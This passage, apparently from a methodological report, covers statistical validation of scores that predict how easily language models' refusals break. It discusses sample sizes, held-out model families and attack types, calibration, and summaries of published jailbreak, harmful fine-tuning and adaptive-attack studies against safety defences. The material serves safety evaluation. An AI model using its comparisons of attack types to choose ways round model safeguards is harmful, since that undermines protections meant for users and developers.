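| Fragile models | Robust models | 95% interval around 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.60 to 1.00 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.65 to 0.95 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.71 to 0.89 |
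| 100 | 100 | 0.74 to 0.86 |

With ten fragile and ten robust models, the same result could come from a nearly useless score or a perfect one. Testing another 80 robust models hardly improves precision, which depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. An assessor can often avoid this waste by using the pilot to find an attack strength that breaks about half of the models.

Shah and colleagues rearranged the formula to solve for sample size. To get a confidence interval no wider than 0.1 around an AUROC of 0.80, a study needs 302 cases if half have the event. No current fragility study has that many, and a study of related models would need even more.

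### Predicting performance in a new family

A buyer whose model comes from a family the score has not been tested on wants to know how well the score will work there. A prediction interval gives a range for the result in one new family. The average over the tested families does not give that range, and its confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty in the average.

*A guide to systematic review and meta-analysis of prediction model performance* (Debray, Damen and colleagues, 2017) shows the difference with EuroSCORE, a score for the risk of death after heart surgery. Over 20 validations, its average AUROC was 0.79, with a confidence interval of 0.77 to 0.81. The prediction interval for a new group of patients was wider, at 0.72 to 0.84. The estimated chance that the AUROC in a new group would exceed 0.75 was 89%.

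To calculate the interval, an assessor first converts each family's AUROC, C, to the log-odds scale, ln(C/(1 − C)), so that the limits cannot go below 0 or above 1. Then

prediction interval = average ± t × √(τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true results between families, and s is the standard error of the average. The multiplier t comes from the t distribution with two fewer degrees of freedom than there are families. It is large when there are few families, because a few results give a poor estimate of how much families differ. (Debray and colleagues recommend estimating τ by restricted maximum likelihood, which standard statistical software can do.)

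Wong and colleagues found that the second version of the Epic model had AUROCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92 in four health systems, each with a margin of error of about 0.01. On the log-odds scale, the average is 1.97 and the standard deviation is 0.42. With four systems, t is 4.3, so the prediction interval for a fifth runs from 0.49 to 0.98. The data cover more than 200,000 hospital visits, but because they come from only four systems, the model could be useless or excellent in the next one.

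The next table shows what happens with more clusters. It assumes an average AUROC of 0.80, a precise measurement in every family, and a τ of 0.4, which is about the spread in the Epic results.

| Families tested | t | Prediction interval for a new family |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.7 | 0.01 to 1.00 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 0.50 to 0.94 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.60 to 0.91 |
| 20 | 2.1 | 0.63 to 0.90 |

With three families, the interval includes almost every possible AUROC, so the test is useless for this purpose. With five, the developer still can't rule out that the score does no better than chance. Ten families are tolerable, and using 20 instead narrows the interval only slightly. Even with unlimited families, the interval would run from 0.65 to 0.90, because the remaining width reflects real differences between families. The developer could narrow it further only by improving the score.

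In practice, the measurement in each family is far from precise. With ten families of 20 independent models each, half of them fragile, the interval would widen to about 0.58 to 0.92. Even this would require 200 models, and the estimate of τ would also be less reliable.

### When the score works in every family tested

Suppose an assessor decides in advance what counts as success in a family, for example an AUROC of at least 0.75, and the score succeeds in all of them. It could still fail in many others. If it fails in a share f of all families, the chance that k randomly chosen families contain no failure is (1 − f)^k. The largest f that gives this result at least a 5% chance is the 95% upper bound:

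f = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Families tested, all successful | The score could still fail in up to |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% of families |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |

One failure in ten families raises the upper bound from 26% to 39%, and getting it down to 5% would then take 93 families instead of 59.

The table also assumes that the assessor can tell success from failure, which is doubtful in small families. In a family with two fragile and two robust models, a useless score has a one-in-three chance of reaching an AUROC of 0.75 or more. If every family were that small, ten successes out of ten would give an upper bound on the failure rate of 39%, not 26%.

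The number of families needed depends on the claim. Three to five can show that a score fails, or support a claim about those families by name. A general claim about new families needs at least ten, each with several fragile and several robust models, and even then the score could fail in a quarter of new families. An assessor who can test only 40 models would learn more about new families by testing four models from each of ten families than ten models from each of four, although the results within each family would be less precise.

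### Released models are not a random sample

Both the prediction interval and the zero-failure table assume that the tested families are a random sample of the families people will use the score on. Fragility studies violate this assumption in several ways.

Researchers pick models that are popular, free to download and small enough for their hardware. The Geometric Fragility Score also needs the base model, so an outside assessor cannot test it on families whose developers release only the finished assistant. Collins and colleagues warn that tests on data chosen because it is available are often misleading. A good result on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models is some evidence that the score works on similar open models, but much weaker evidence that it works on models from a developer with unusual training methods.

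The families are also related to each other, because developers train on the same public text and safety datasets, and some use answers from competitors' models. Ten families may therefore provide less information than ten unrelated families would, just as ten models from one family provide less than ten unrelated models. The bounds in the table would then be too optimistic.

An assessor can reduce the problem by listing every family that meets the prediction's conditions, then testing all of them or a random sample. The list may well contain fewer than 59 families, since Helm and colleagues' collection covered only 24 providers. If the score succeeded in 24 independent families, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 12%.

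If those 24 were all the existing families, the assessor would have tested every one, so there would be no sampling error for them. The bound would then matter only for families not yet released, which nobody can sample at random.

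## Testing on attack types the score has not seen

A score that works on new model families can still fail against a new kind of attack. To check for this, an assessor needs results from at least four attack types, with two different attacks of each type if possible. Further attacks add little unless they work in a new way, so testing a score on thirty prompt attacks can be less informative than testing it on one prompt attack and one fine-tuning attack.

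### Four types of attack

The most useful way to group attacks is by what the attacker changes.

| Attack type | What changes | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompts | Only the text of the request | Access to the chat |
| Harmless fine-tuning | The weights, through data with no harmful content | The weights, or a fine-tuning service |
| Harmful fine-tuning | The weights, through examples of harmful compliance | The weights, or a fine-tuning service |
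| Changes to activations | The numbers the model computes while it answers | The weights |

A long list of attacks may cover only one of these types. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran 30 published attacks on ten models. They sort the attacks by four ways of searching for a prompt and five ways of packaging the request, but none of the 30 changes a model's weights or activations.

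*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how attack types relate. The team used eight methods to train copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to lose hazardous biology knowledge, and saved eight checkpoints for each method. Adding one model released by other researchers brought the total to 65 checkpoints. They ran 11 attacks on every checkpoint and measured how much of the knowledge came back.

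The success rates of the five prompt attacks correlated with each other at 0.78 to 0.97. Those of the six tampering attacks, which change weights or activations, generally correlated more weakly, both with each other and with the prompt attacks. Three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation, so the 11 attacks gave far fewer than 11 independent results.

The four types fit these data only roughly. Harmless fine-tuning behaved much like the simpler prompt attacks. The two forms of harmful fine-tuning, LoRA and full, resembled each other less than prompt attacks resembled activation attacks. Guo and colleagues' results also differed sharply between LoRA and full fine-tuning, so an assessor who can run two harmful fine-tuning attacks should choose one of each.

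All 65 checkpoints came from one model, and they had lost knowledge, which is different from learning to refuse. Che and colleagues repeated the analysis on nine Llama models, eight of them trained to refuse, and three patterns accounted for 96% of the variation. Nine models can show at most eight patterns, so this result is less impressive than it sounds.

### How little similar attacks add

The design effect, used earlier for related models, also applies to attacks. Nine attacks whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.8 across models provide as much information as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent attacks. A thousand such attacks would still provide less information than 1.25 independent attacks.

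The next table assumes a correlation of 0.8 between attacks of the same type and 0.3 between attacks of different types. The 0.3 is a guess, but any value well below 0.8 leads to the same conclusion.

| Attacks tested | Effective number |
|---|---|
| Nine prompt attacks | 1.2 |
| TamperBench's nine (six harmful fine-tuning, two harmless fine-tuning, one activation) | 1.7 |
| Four, one of each type | 2.1 |
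| Nine, spread over all four types | 2.2 |

Four well-chosen attacks test the score nearly as well as nine. The main reason to run a second attack of each type is to check that attacks of the same type produce similar results.

The correlation between two attacks also limits what success against one implies about the other. Suppose a score has a correlation of a with compliance after attack A, and the outcomes of attacks A and B have a correlation of r. The score's correlation with compliance after B must then lie in the range

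a × r ± √((1 − a²)(1 − r²))

If a is 0.7 and r is 0.8, the range is 0.13 to 0.99, so the score must do at least slightly better than chance against B. If r is only 0.2, the range is −0.56 to 0.84, and the score could rank models in the wrong order.

A predictor's sign can differ between attacks. Across 30 open models, *Safety Paradox* (Hoang, Le and colleagues, 2026) found that models better at recognizing harmful content tended to be more vulnerable to one prompt attack (r = 0.80). An average can hide such a reversal. For example, a score with an AUROC of 0.9 on three attack types and 0.3 on the fourth has an average of 0.75.

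### Estimating the correlation between attacks

An assessor can estimate the effective number of attacks from a pilot study:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each attack. Enter compliance rates, since "broke" or "held" discards most of the differences between models.
2. Repeat every attack on every model with a new random seed. The correlation between an attack's two sets of results is its reliability.
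3. Correlate each pair of attacks, using the first set of results. Divide each correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.
4. Square the number of attacks and divide by the sum of all the entries in the corrected correlation table, including the 1s on the diagonal.

The third step is a standard correction for noise, which Chang and colleagues also used when they compared models. Without it, attacks look more different than they are. For example, if two attacks have an observed correlation of 0.6 and each has a reliability of 0.75, the corrected correlation is 0.8.

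*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) shows why the repeat runs matter. The paper compares seven safeguards by which harmful requests got past each one, and it found no evidence that any pair shared weaknesses of its own. Correlations between pairs ranged from 0.488 to 0.646, excluding pairs that involved one safeguard, a guard model, but two independent runs of the same attack with no safeguard agreed about as well. Without that comparison, the correlations would look like substantial shared weakness.

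The guard model's correlations with the other six safeguards were between 0.014 and 0.110, because it blocked almost everything and its results hardly varied. An attack that breaks nearly every model will also correlate weakly with other attacks, but that doesn't make it a useful extra test. The assessor should weaken such an attack until the models' results differ, or leave it out of the calculation.

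With 21 independent models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.8 runs from about 0.56 to 0.92. Even across this wide range, nine attacks would be equivalent to only 1.1 to 1.6 independent attacks. Related models would widen the interval.

### Holding out families and attack types together

Leave-one-attack-type-out testing works like leaving out one family at a time, and the developer has to leave out all attacks of one type together. If the developer holds out fine-tuning on French examples but keeps five other kinds of harmful fine-tuning, the score has already been fitted to nearly the same attack.

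Che and colleagues ran a related test, but they predicted attack results from other attack results rather than from a score. They tried to predict how much damage the best prompt attack would do to checkpoints from an unlearning method that was not used to fit the predictor. With four attacks as predictors, the fit improved from 0.77 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect, when tampering attacks were included. Tampering attacks did not consistently help predict average damage. The two strongest prompt attacks had a correlation of 0.88, and Che and colleagues warn that a truly new attack may be less like the known ones.

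A developer who wants to claim that a score works on new families and new attacks has to hold out both at once. Drug researchers have the same problem when they predict how strongly a drug binds to a protein. In *Toward more realistic drug–target interaction predictions*, Pahikkala, Airola and colleagues (2014) distinguish four tests by whether only the drug, only the protein, both or neither appeared in the training data. They argue that some near-perfect published results came partly from testing only the easiest case, in which both had appeared.

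The grid below shows one round of the equivalent test for a fragility score, with Gemma as the held-out family and activation attacks as the held-out type.

| Family | Prompts | Harmless fine-tuning | Harmful fine-tuning | Activations (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Build | Build | Build | Test: new attack type |
| Qwen | Build | Build | Build | Test: new attack type |
| Mistral | Build | Build | Build | Test: new attack type |
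| Gemma (held out) | Test: new family | Test: new family | Test: new family | Test: both new |

The cells support different claims:

- **New attack type:** the score works on familiar families when attackers use a new method.
- **New family:** the score works on an unfamiliar developer's models under familiar attacks.
- **Both new:** the score works on an unfamiliar developer's models under a new method. Good results here are the strongest evidence.
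- **Build:** these cells support only a claim about similar models under the same attacks, and even that needs the bootstrap correction for overfitting.

To test the "both new" cell properly, the developer must build the score without any results from that cell's row or column. Pahikkala and colleagues divided drugs and proteins into three groups each. In each round, they built their model on four-ninths of the data, tested it on one-ninth and set aside the rest. A fragility study can use the set-aside cells to test the two weaker claims. With ten families and four attack types, each round would have 27 cells for building the score, nine for testing it on a new attack type, three for testing it on a new family and one for testing it on both.

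In biology, whether the tested items had appeared in the training data made a large difference. Kpanou, Osseni and colleagues (2021) found in *On the robustness of generalization of drug–drug interaction models* that their models accurately identified new interactions between known drugs but generalised poorly to unseen drugs. *SPRINT*, a paper on predicting which human proteins interact, reports that earlier studies had tested almost entirely on pairs in which both proteins also appeared in the training data, though such pairs made up only 19.2% of those in a large database of human protein interactions.

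None of the four published fragility measures has results for more than two attack types, so nobody can yet fill in this grid for any of them. Even a full grid would cover only four types, and a score that succeeded on all four could still fail on up to 53% of types, by the formula used earlier for families. That bound assumes that the tested types are a random sample of all types, which is implausible because attackers invent new methods to get round existing protections.

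### Attackers choose the weak point

Doctors can reasonably judge a risk score by its average performance over the patients they see. An average is riskier with attackers, who choose their method and need only one that works. Suppose two models comply with harmful requests at these rates after four attacks:

| Attack type | Hours of work | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1 | 10% | 40% |
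| Harmless fine-tuning | 2 | 10% | 40% |
| Harmful fine-tuning | 4 | 95% | 45% |
| Activations | 10 | 5% | 50% |
| **Average** | | **30%** | **44%** |
| **Worst case** | | **95%** | **50%** |
| **Worst case within two hours** | | **10%** | **40%** |

Model X is safer on average and when an attacker has two hours, but far more dangerous when the attacker has four. The average is the right summary only for a user who expects each attack to occur equally often, which is unlikely.

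Real models also differ in their weak points. *MMJailBench* (2026) tested models that accept images as well as text. Rewording the request changed the attack success rate by over 80 percentage points for some models, while others were more sensitive to whether the instruction was given as text or in an image.

An average across attacks can make a model look safer than it is. Hossain and colleagues found that a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct hardened with the TAR defence still refused 38% of harmful requests on average after malicious attacks, compared with 10% for the ordinary version. But its worst-case harmfulness was only slightly lower, at 0.76 compared with 0.88.

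An unlimited worst case is no better, because it hardly differs between models, as TamperBench showed. The worst case within a stated budget avoids both problems. The budget should cover access as well as effort, because once attackers have the weights, the most damaging attacks can also need the least compute. Che and colleagues counted at most 16 forward and 16 backward passes through the model for their fine-tuning attacks, compared with 5,120 to 25,600 forward passes for one kind of prompt search.

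If a score gives a separate probability for each attack type, the user should not average them. Suppose the predicted risks are 10%, 10%, 60% and 5%, which average 21%. The chance that at least one attack succeeds is between 60%, the largest single risk, and 85%, the sum of all four. It would be 69% if the attacks were independent and closer to 60% if they were strongly correlated.

### Attackers who adapt

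The budget also has to allow for attackers who study their target. Most safety tests use a fixed list of attacks, which can badly understate the risk. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the 12.

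Two later papers found much smaller differences. In *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026), a defence held in 94% of cases against a fixed set of attacks and in 87% against an adaptive attacker. The adaptive test had only 30 scenarios, so the difference is about two scenarios. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a defence that works outside the model. An adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. But the adaptive test used only one hand-written method, and a more determined attacker might have done better.

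Refusals are part of the model, so the results of Nasr and colleagues are probably the better guide for fragility scores. A score that predicts resistance to a fixed list of prompts may be a poor predictor of resistance to an attacker who adapts. The study should therefore include at least one adaptive attacker, either a person or a program, that gets the same time for every model and does not know the scores. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large resources because they wanted to know whether each defence would break at all. The time an attacker needs is more informative for a fragility score.

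### The cost of the grid

A full grid of 21 models, nine attacks and 40 trials takes 21 × 9 × 40 = 7,560 runs. Hossain and colleagues did 6,741 because they ran the compute-heavy embedding attack only once per model. Running it 40 times on every model would have taken about as much compute as 6,300 fine-tuning runs, nearly doubling the total compute.

Testing in stages is much cheaper. The plan below uses one attack of each type, with a single fixed setting for the activation attack.

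| Stage | Models | Attacks and settings | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 5 from the development cohort | 3 attacks × 40 settings, plus the activation attack | 605 |
| Main test | The other 16 | 3 attacks × the 10 best settings, plus the activation attack | 496 |
| Second attacks | 4 of the 16, chosen at random | 3 new attacks of the same types × 10 settings | 120 |
| Deeper search | 8 random cases in which a model held | 30 more settings each | 240 |
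| **Total** | | | **1,461** |

This is about a fifth of the full grid, and it includes prompt attacks, which TamperBench leaves out. The 6,099 runs saved would be enough for the main test on nearly 200 more models, if that many suitable ones existed. Those runs are probably best used to test more families, since the number of families limits most fragility studies.

The main risk is that ten settings chosen on five models will miss settings that break the other models. The deeper search checks for this. If it breaks two of the eight models that had held, about a quarter of the "held" results may be wrong. If it breaks none, the true share could still be as high as 31%, so a larger sample would be better. The assessor must choose models for the deeper search at random, not by score, or the errors could make the score look more accurate than it is.

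An assessor who only needs to know whether a model breaks can save more runs by stopping at the first setting that breaks it. This doesn't bias the result if every model has the same maximum number of settings, because later runs cannot undo a break.

Assessors can now also add published prompt attacks quickly. Fang and colleagues built a system that turns a paper into working code in 28 minutes on average. Across 30 attacks, the average success rate was almost the same as the papers had reported, but the differences for individual attacks ranged from −16 to +20 percentage points. An assessor should therefore attribute the results to the generated code, not to the original attack.

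### Attacks nobody has tested

On a strict view, a developer should claim that a score is valid only for the attack types it was tested on. Passing tests on prompts and harmless fine-tuning would then not support any claim about activation attacks. One objection is that this is too narrow to be useful, because users also need protection from attacks nobody has invented yet.

Che and colleagues offer a partial solution, which is to test models with stronger attacks than expected, as engineers test buildings under heavier loads than expected. In 64 of their 65 checkpoints, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning also matched or beat a secret attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, in 60 of the 65. A model that withstands harmful fine-tuning will therefore probably withstand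 many new prompt attacks.

But this safety margin is unreliable. On the nine Llama models in the refusal experiment, fine-tuning did not generally beat a private multi-turn attack. Results for tampering and ordinary prompt attacks also showed no clear correlation, though nine models are too few to rule one out. And since almost no current model withstands determined harmful fine-tuning, nearly all of them would fail the test, so it would not help a buyer choose between them.

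The score's claims should therefore follow the strict view, and its users have to deal with unknown attacks in other ways. A company that hosts its own model can watch for misuse and withdraw the model if a new attack appears. A developer who releases the weights can do neither, and should not treat a low fragility score as evidence of safety against untested attack types.

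## Turning the score into a probability and checking it

The tests on new families and attack types mostly check ranking. Checking calibration requires probabilities, which most fragility scores don't give. Gemma-2-9B's Geometric Fragility Score of 1.315, for example, has no units and doesn't show whether the risk is 10% or 80%. Lee and colleagues describe their fine-tuning result as "not a calibrated forecast".

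### From a score to a probability

The usual way to convert a score is logistic regression, which machine-learning researchers call Platt scaling when they use it for this purpose:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b × score

Here p is the probability of the event, and the left-hand side is its log-odds. The constant a shifts all the risks up or down, and the slope b determines how quickly risk rises with the score. For example, if a is −8 and b is 5, a score of 1.2 gives a risk of 12%, 1.6 gives 50% and 2.0 gives 88%. A program finds the values of a and b that make the outcomes in the development cohort most probable. The developer then freezes both numbers with the rest of the score.

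Each event needs its own a and b. A score of 1.6 might mean a 5% risk after five harmless training examples and a 95% risk after 200.

### Why five models cannot supply the mapping

Suppose the event is full compliance after 200 harmless examples. Of the five initially safe models, all but Gemma reached full compliance. Gemma also has the lowest score, and the next lowest is Qwen-2.5-3B's, at 1.468. Any cut-off between these two scores therefore classifies all five models correctly, which statisticians call complete separation.

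Nothing now stops the program from making the slope steeper and steeper. The table shows what happens if the 50% point lies halfway between Gemma and Qwen-2.5-3B.

| Slope b | Predicted risk, Gemma | Predicted risk, Qwen-2.5-3B | Probability of all five outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 82% | 0.67 |
| 50 | 2% | 98% | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 99.95% | 0.999 |

Every increase in the slope improves the fit, so the best slope is infinite. Some software stops at an arbitrary large value without warning the user. The resulting mapping would assign almost no risk to a model that scores 1.38 and near-certain failure to one that scores 1.40, based only on a gap between two models' scores.

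Defining the event differently doesn't help. If a model counts as broken when it complies with over half of the requests after five examples, only Tulu-3 breaks. It has the highest score, so the score again separates the models perfectly. With ten or more examples, every model breaks by this definition, so there is no variation in the outcome to fit.

Separation is weak evidence that a score works. With one survivor among five models, a useless score would separate the data two times in five, because separation occurs whenever the survivor ranks first or last. *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024), a paper on statistical methods for trials, simulated data with no real effect and found complete separation in 18% of samples of size 49, 3.4% of samples of size 98 and no samples of size 490.

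The standard remedy is Firth's correction, a penalty that keeps the slope finite. In the simplest case, a two-by-two table of counts, it amounts to adding half a case to each cell. Applied to the five models, it gives a slope of about 3 and these risks:

| Model | Score | Risk with Firth's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.315 | 48% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 1.468 | 59% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.670 | 73% |
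| Qwen-2.5-14B | 1.899 | 84% |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 2.285 | 94% |

The 95% interval for the slope includes zero, so the data are compatible with no relationship between the score and risk, even though these forecasts look sensible. The correction also pulls predictions towards 50%, and with five models it strongly affects the result.

A developer should fix a larger number of models in advance and use Firth's correction if separation remains, rather than keep adding models until it disappears. *Bring More Data!—A Good Advice?* (Šinkovec, Geroldinger and Heinze, 2019) tested the second approach in 72 simulated scenarios. In the worst scenario, it needed almost 12 times as many cases on average. Firth's correction on the original data made better use of each case in 68 of the 72. But the correction did badly in some of the smallest samples, which had 80 cases, so it cannot make a study of five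 models reliable.

### Four levels of calibration

Once a mapping exists, an assessor can test its probabilities on new models. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before.

**Mean calibration** requires the average predicted risk to match the share of models that break. The usual measure is the ratio of observed to expected failures. In the earlier ten-model example, the predictions added up to eight failures and four models broke, so the ratio was 0.5. A ratio of 1 is a weak result by itself, because a score that gave every model the average risk would also achieve it.

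**Weak calibration** also requires the right spread. The assessor fits a second logistic regression, this time to the new models:

log-odds of breaking = intercept + slope × log-odds of the predicted risk

The ideal intercept is 0 and the ideal slope is 1. When assessors use the intercept to measure general over- or underestimation, they first fix the slope at 1. The table shows what share of models would actually break under three kinds of error.

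| Predicted risk | Too extreme (slope 0.5, intercept 0) | Too timid (slope 2, intercept 0) | Too high (slope 1, intercept −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 1% | 4% |
| 30% | 40% | 16% | 14% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 27% |
| 70% | 60% | 84% | 46% |
| 90% | 75% | 99% | 77% |

For the first column, the log-odds of 90% are ln(9) = 2.2. Half of that is 1.1, which corresponds to 75%. Overfitted scores usually err in this direction, giving predictions that are too extreme. A developer who released every model with a predicted risk of 10% would then see a quarter of them break.

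**Moderate calibration** is what most people mean by "calibration". It means, for example, that 30% of the models with a predicted risk of 30% break. A score can have a perfect intercept and slope and still fail this test. Suppose equal numbers of models have predicted risks of 10%, 30%, 70% and 90%, and the shares that break are 15%, 17%, 83% and 85%. The intercept is 0 and the slope is 1, but the score only separates low-risk models from high-risk ones, so a company would be wrong to pay more for a model at 10% than for one at 30%.

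**Strong calibration** requires the predicted risk to be right for every combination of inputs. The Geometric Fragility Score adds up results from dozens of layers, so two models can reach 1.5 in different ways. Strong calibration would require both to have the same risk. Van Calster and colleagues consider this unattainable in practice and recommend aiming for moderate calibration. They prove that decisions based on a moderately calibrated score are, on average, at least as good as treating every case alike.

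That guarantee applies only to the mix of cases in which the calibration holds. Suppose a score gives every Llama and every Qwen model a 50% risk, and 80% of the Llamas and 20% of the Qwens break. The score is moderately calibrated overall if there are equal numbers of each, but it understates the risk by 30 percentage points for a company that uses only Llamas.

### Drawing and reading the curve

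A calibration curve is the main test of moderate calibration. An assessor can draw one in five steps:

1. Put the predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the observed share of failures on the vertical axis, and draw the diagonal where they are equal.
2. Code each model as 1 if it broke and 0 if it held, and fit a smooth curve to these outcomes. The common methods are loess, which relies on nearby cases at each point, and splines, which join short curved pieces. The result depends on how much smoothing they apply, so the assessor should fix the settings in advance.
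3. Add a 95% confidence band.
4. Stop the curve where the predictions stop.
5. Underneath, show how the predicted risks were distributed, separately for models that broke and models that held.

The score overestimates risk where the curve lies below the diagonal and underestimates it where the curve lies above. A curve that starts above the diagonal and ends below it indicates predictions that are too extreme. With 40 models, the band around the curve will probably include the diagonal almost everywhere, but it will also include many badly calibrated curves.

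Many papers instead sort cases into groups by predicted risk and plot one point per group. *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling* (Barreñada, Campo and colleagues, 2025) points out that this discards information and that the result depends on the number of groups. These problems are worse in small samples. With 40 models in ten groups of four, the observed share of models that break in a group can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. If every model in a group has a true risk of 50%, the chance that exactly two of the four break is only 37.5%.

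The Hosmer–Lemeshow test uses the same kind of grouping to produce a single p-value. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) advise against it because the p-value doesn't indicate the type or size of the error. The test also has little power, so a badly calibrated score can easily pass it in a small study.

### Why small studies make calibration look worse

Machine-learning papers often report the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and observed risk across the groups. This number is too high in small samples. A perfectly calibrated score has a true error of zero, but if its predictions were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, its measured error would average about 0.16 with 40 models in ten groups, about 0.12 with the same models in five groups, and about 0.05 even with 400 models in ten groups.

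Smooth curves have the same problem. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026) explain why in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*. A curve estimated from limited data is too high in some places and too low in others. Calibration summaries ignore the sign of each gap, so these errors add up instead of cancelling out. In one illustration, the true gap at one place on the curve is 1 percentage point, but the estimated gap would average 2.5.

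A small test sample can make a score look less accurate than it is. One study tested a score that predicts death after a heart attack. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was 1.3 percentage points in samples of 500 patients, but only 0.44 with 32,000. Even a perfectly calibrated score would have shown a gap of about 1.2 points with 500 patients, so nearly all of the apparent error in the small samples could have been noise.

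An assessor can estimate this noise floor by multiplying the curve's average standard error by 0.8. If the standard error averages 10 percentage points, which is optimistic for a few dozen models, a perfectly calibrated score will seem to be off by 8 points.

The correction that worked best in the simulations shrinks all the gaps along the curve by the same factor, chosen so that the remaining error plus the expected noise equals the observed error. It lowered the heart-attack score's gap to 0.67 points with 500 patients and 0.39 with 32,000. It removed too much when the true error was moderate or large, so assessors should report the uncorrected figure too.

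This bias matters most when comparing model families. If a score is equally accurate for Llama and Gemma models but the study includes 20 Llamas and four Gemmas, it will tend to look less accurate on Gemma. Ordinary bootstrap intervals don't reveal the problem. An average of absolute gaps is always above zero, so the interval can never include a perfect result.

### How many models a calibration test needs

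The observed-to-expected ratio needs the fewest. In part 3 of the *BMJ* series, Riley and colleagues give the formula

N = (1 − φ)/(φ × SE²)

where φ is the share of models that break and SE is the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio. For a ratio of 1 with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 1.25, SE must be ln(1.25)/1.96 = 0.114. If half the models break, N is about 77. If only a fifth break, it is about 310.

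The earlier rule of thumb, 100 cases with the event and 100 without, is for the intercept and slope. A smooth curve needs at least 200 of each. The next table gives the 95% intervals to expect for a perfectly calibrated score with an AUROC of 0.80 when half the models break. The slope intervals also assume that the predicted log-odds are normally distributed in each outcome group.

| Independent models | Observed-to-expected ratio | Calibration slope |
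|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.65 to 1.55 | 0.02 to 1.98 |
| 40 | 0.73 to 1.36 | 0.31 to 1.69 |
| 77 | 0.80 to 1.25 | 0.50 to 1.50 |
| 200 | 0.87 to 1.15 | 0.69 to 1.31 |
| 400 | 0.91 to 1.10 | 0.78 to 1.22 |

With 40 models, a perfectly calibrated score could easily appear to have a calibration slope of 0.5 instead of 1. In a simulation by Van Calster and colleagues (2016), one score had a slope of 0.75 when tested on 100 patients and 1.00 when tested on 10,000.

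Even the rules of thumb can be too lenient. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, found that 200 events can still give an imprecise estimate of the calibration slope, particularly when the predictions are close together. If a score gives every model a risk between 40% and 60%, it is hard to tell whether those risks are spread too widely or too narrowly. Snell and colleagues calculated that testing a score for predicting blood clots in the leg would need 2,430 patients, 531 of them with clots.

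Calibration curves need the most data. Riley and colleagues simulated the covid-19 score described earlier, with predicted probabilities that were exactly right. At a predicted risk of 90%, the curves from samples of 100 patients still ranged from about 60% to 100%. With 949 patients, the curves differed by only 5 to 15 percentage points over most of the range of predicted risks.

An assessor can make the same plot before attacking any models by simulating outcomes from the score's predictions and drawing a curve for each simulated study. If these curves cover most of the plot, the real curve will be too uninformative to be worth drawing.

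All these numbers assume independent models. With four models per family and a correlation of 0.5 within families, the design effect is 2.5, so matching 77 independent models takes about 190 models from 48 families. Those 48 families are twice the number of providers in the collection that Helm and colleagues used. Fewer models would be needed if the predictions already accounted for some of the resemblance within families.

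### What a few dozen models allow

An assessor with 40 models from ten families can still make three useful checks. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) accept reporting only the intercept and slope when data are scarce.

The assessor should first compare expected and observed failures in each family. A large error in one family is only weak evidence that the score doesn't transfer. For example, if a score correctly gives each of four models a 60% risk and their failures are independent, there is still a 13% chance that all four fail. Large errors in several families are stronger evidence.

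The second check is the calibration slope over all the models, with its interval. An interval from 0.1 to 0.7 would show that the predictions are too extreme. An interval from 0.3 to 1.7 would be too wide to show whether they are too extreme or too moderate, and the assessor should not describe it as good calibration.

Finally, the assessor can estimate how much calibration varies between families. Barreñada and colleagues developed methods that produce an average calibration curve, a curve for each cluster and a prediction interval for a new cluster. They tried the methods on an ovarian cancer score with 2,489 patients in 14 clusters, where the share of malignant tumours ranged from 16% to 72%. The median cluster had 189 patients, far more than the number of models in any family. A fragility study could use a simpler version, in which all families share one slope and each has its own intercept.

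The intercept is also the easiest parameter to correct. Suppose a company attacks six models from a new family. Their predicted risks are 90%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 50% and 50%, which add up to four expected failures, but only two models fail. Lowering the intercept by 1.58 subtracts that amount from every model's log-odds and brings the expected number of failures down to two. A prediction of 90% then becomes 65%, and one of 50% becomes 17%.

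Six models are too few to trust this correction fully. Its 95% interval runs from −3.4 to +0.2, so the original predictions might have been right. If earlier tests showed that intercepts vary between families with a standard deviation of 0.8, the company should apply only about 40% of the correction, and the 90% prediction would become 82%. This partial correction also works when all or none of a family's models break, whereas the full correction would be infinite.

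Correcting the slope as well, or refitting the whole score, takes more data than a single family is likely to provide. The company also needs to test any correction on other models, because it chose the correction to fit the six it has already used.

### Scores used only for ranking

An auditor who will attack the ten highest-scoring models on a list, whatever their scores, needs only the ranking and doesn't have to turn the score into a probability or check that probability.

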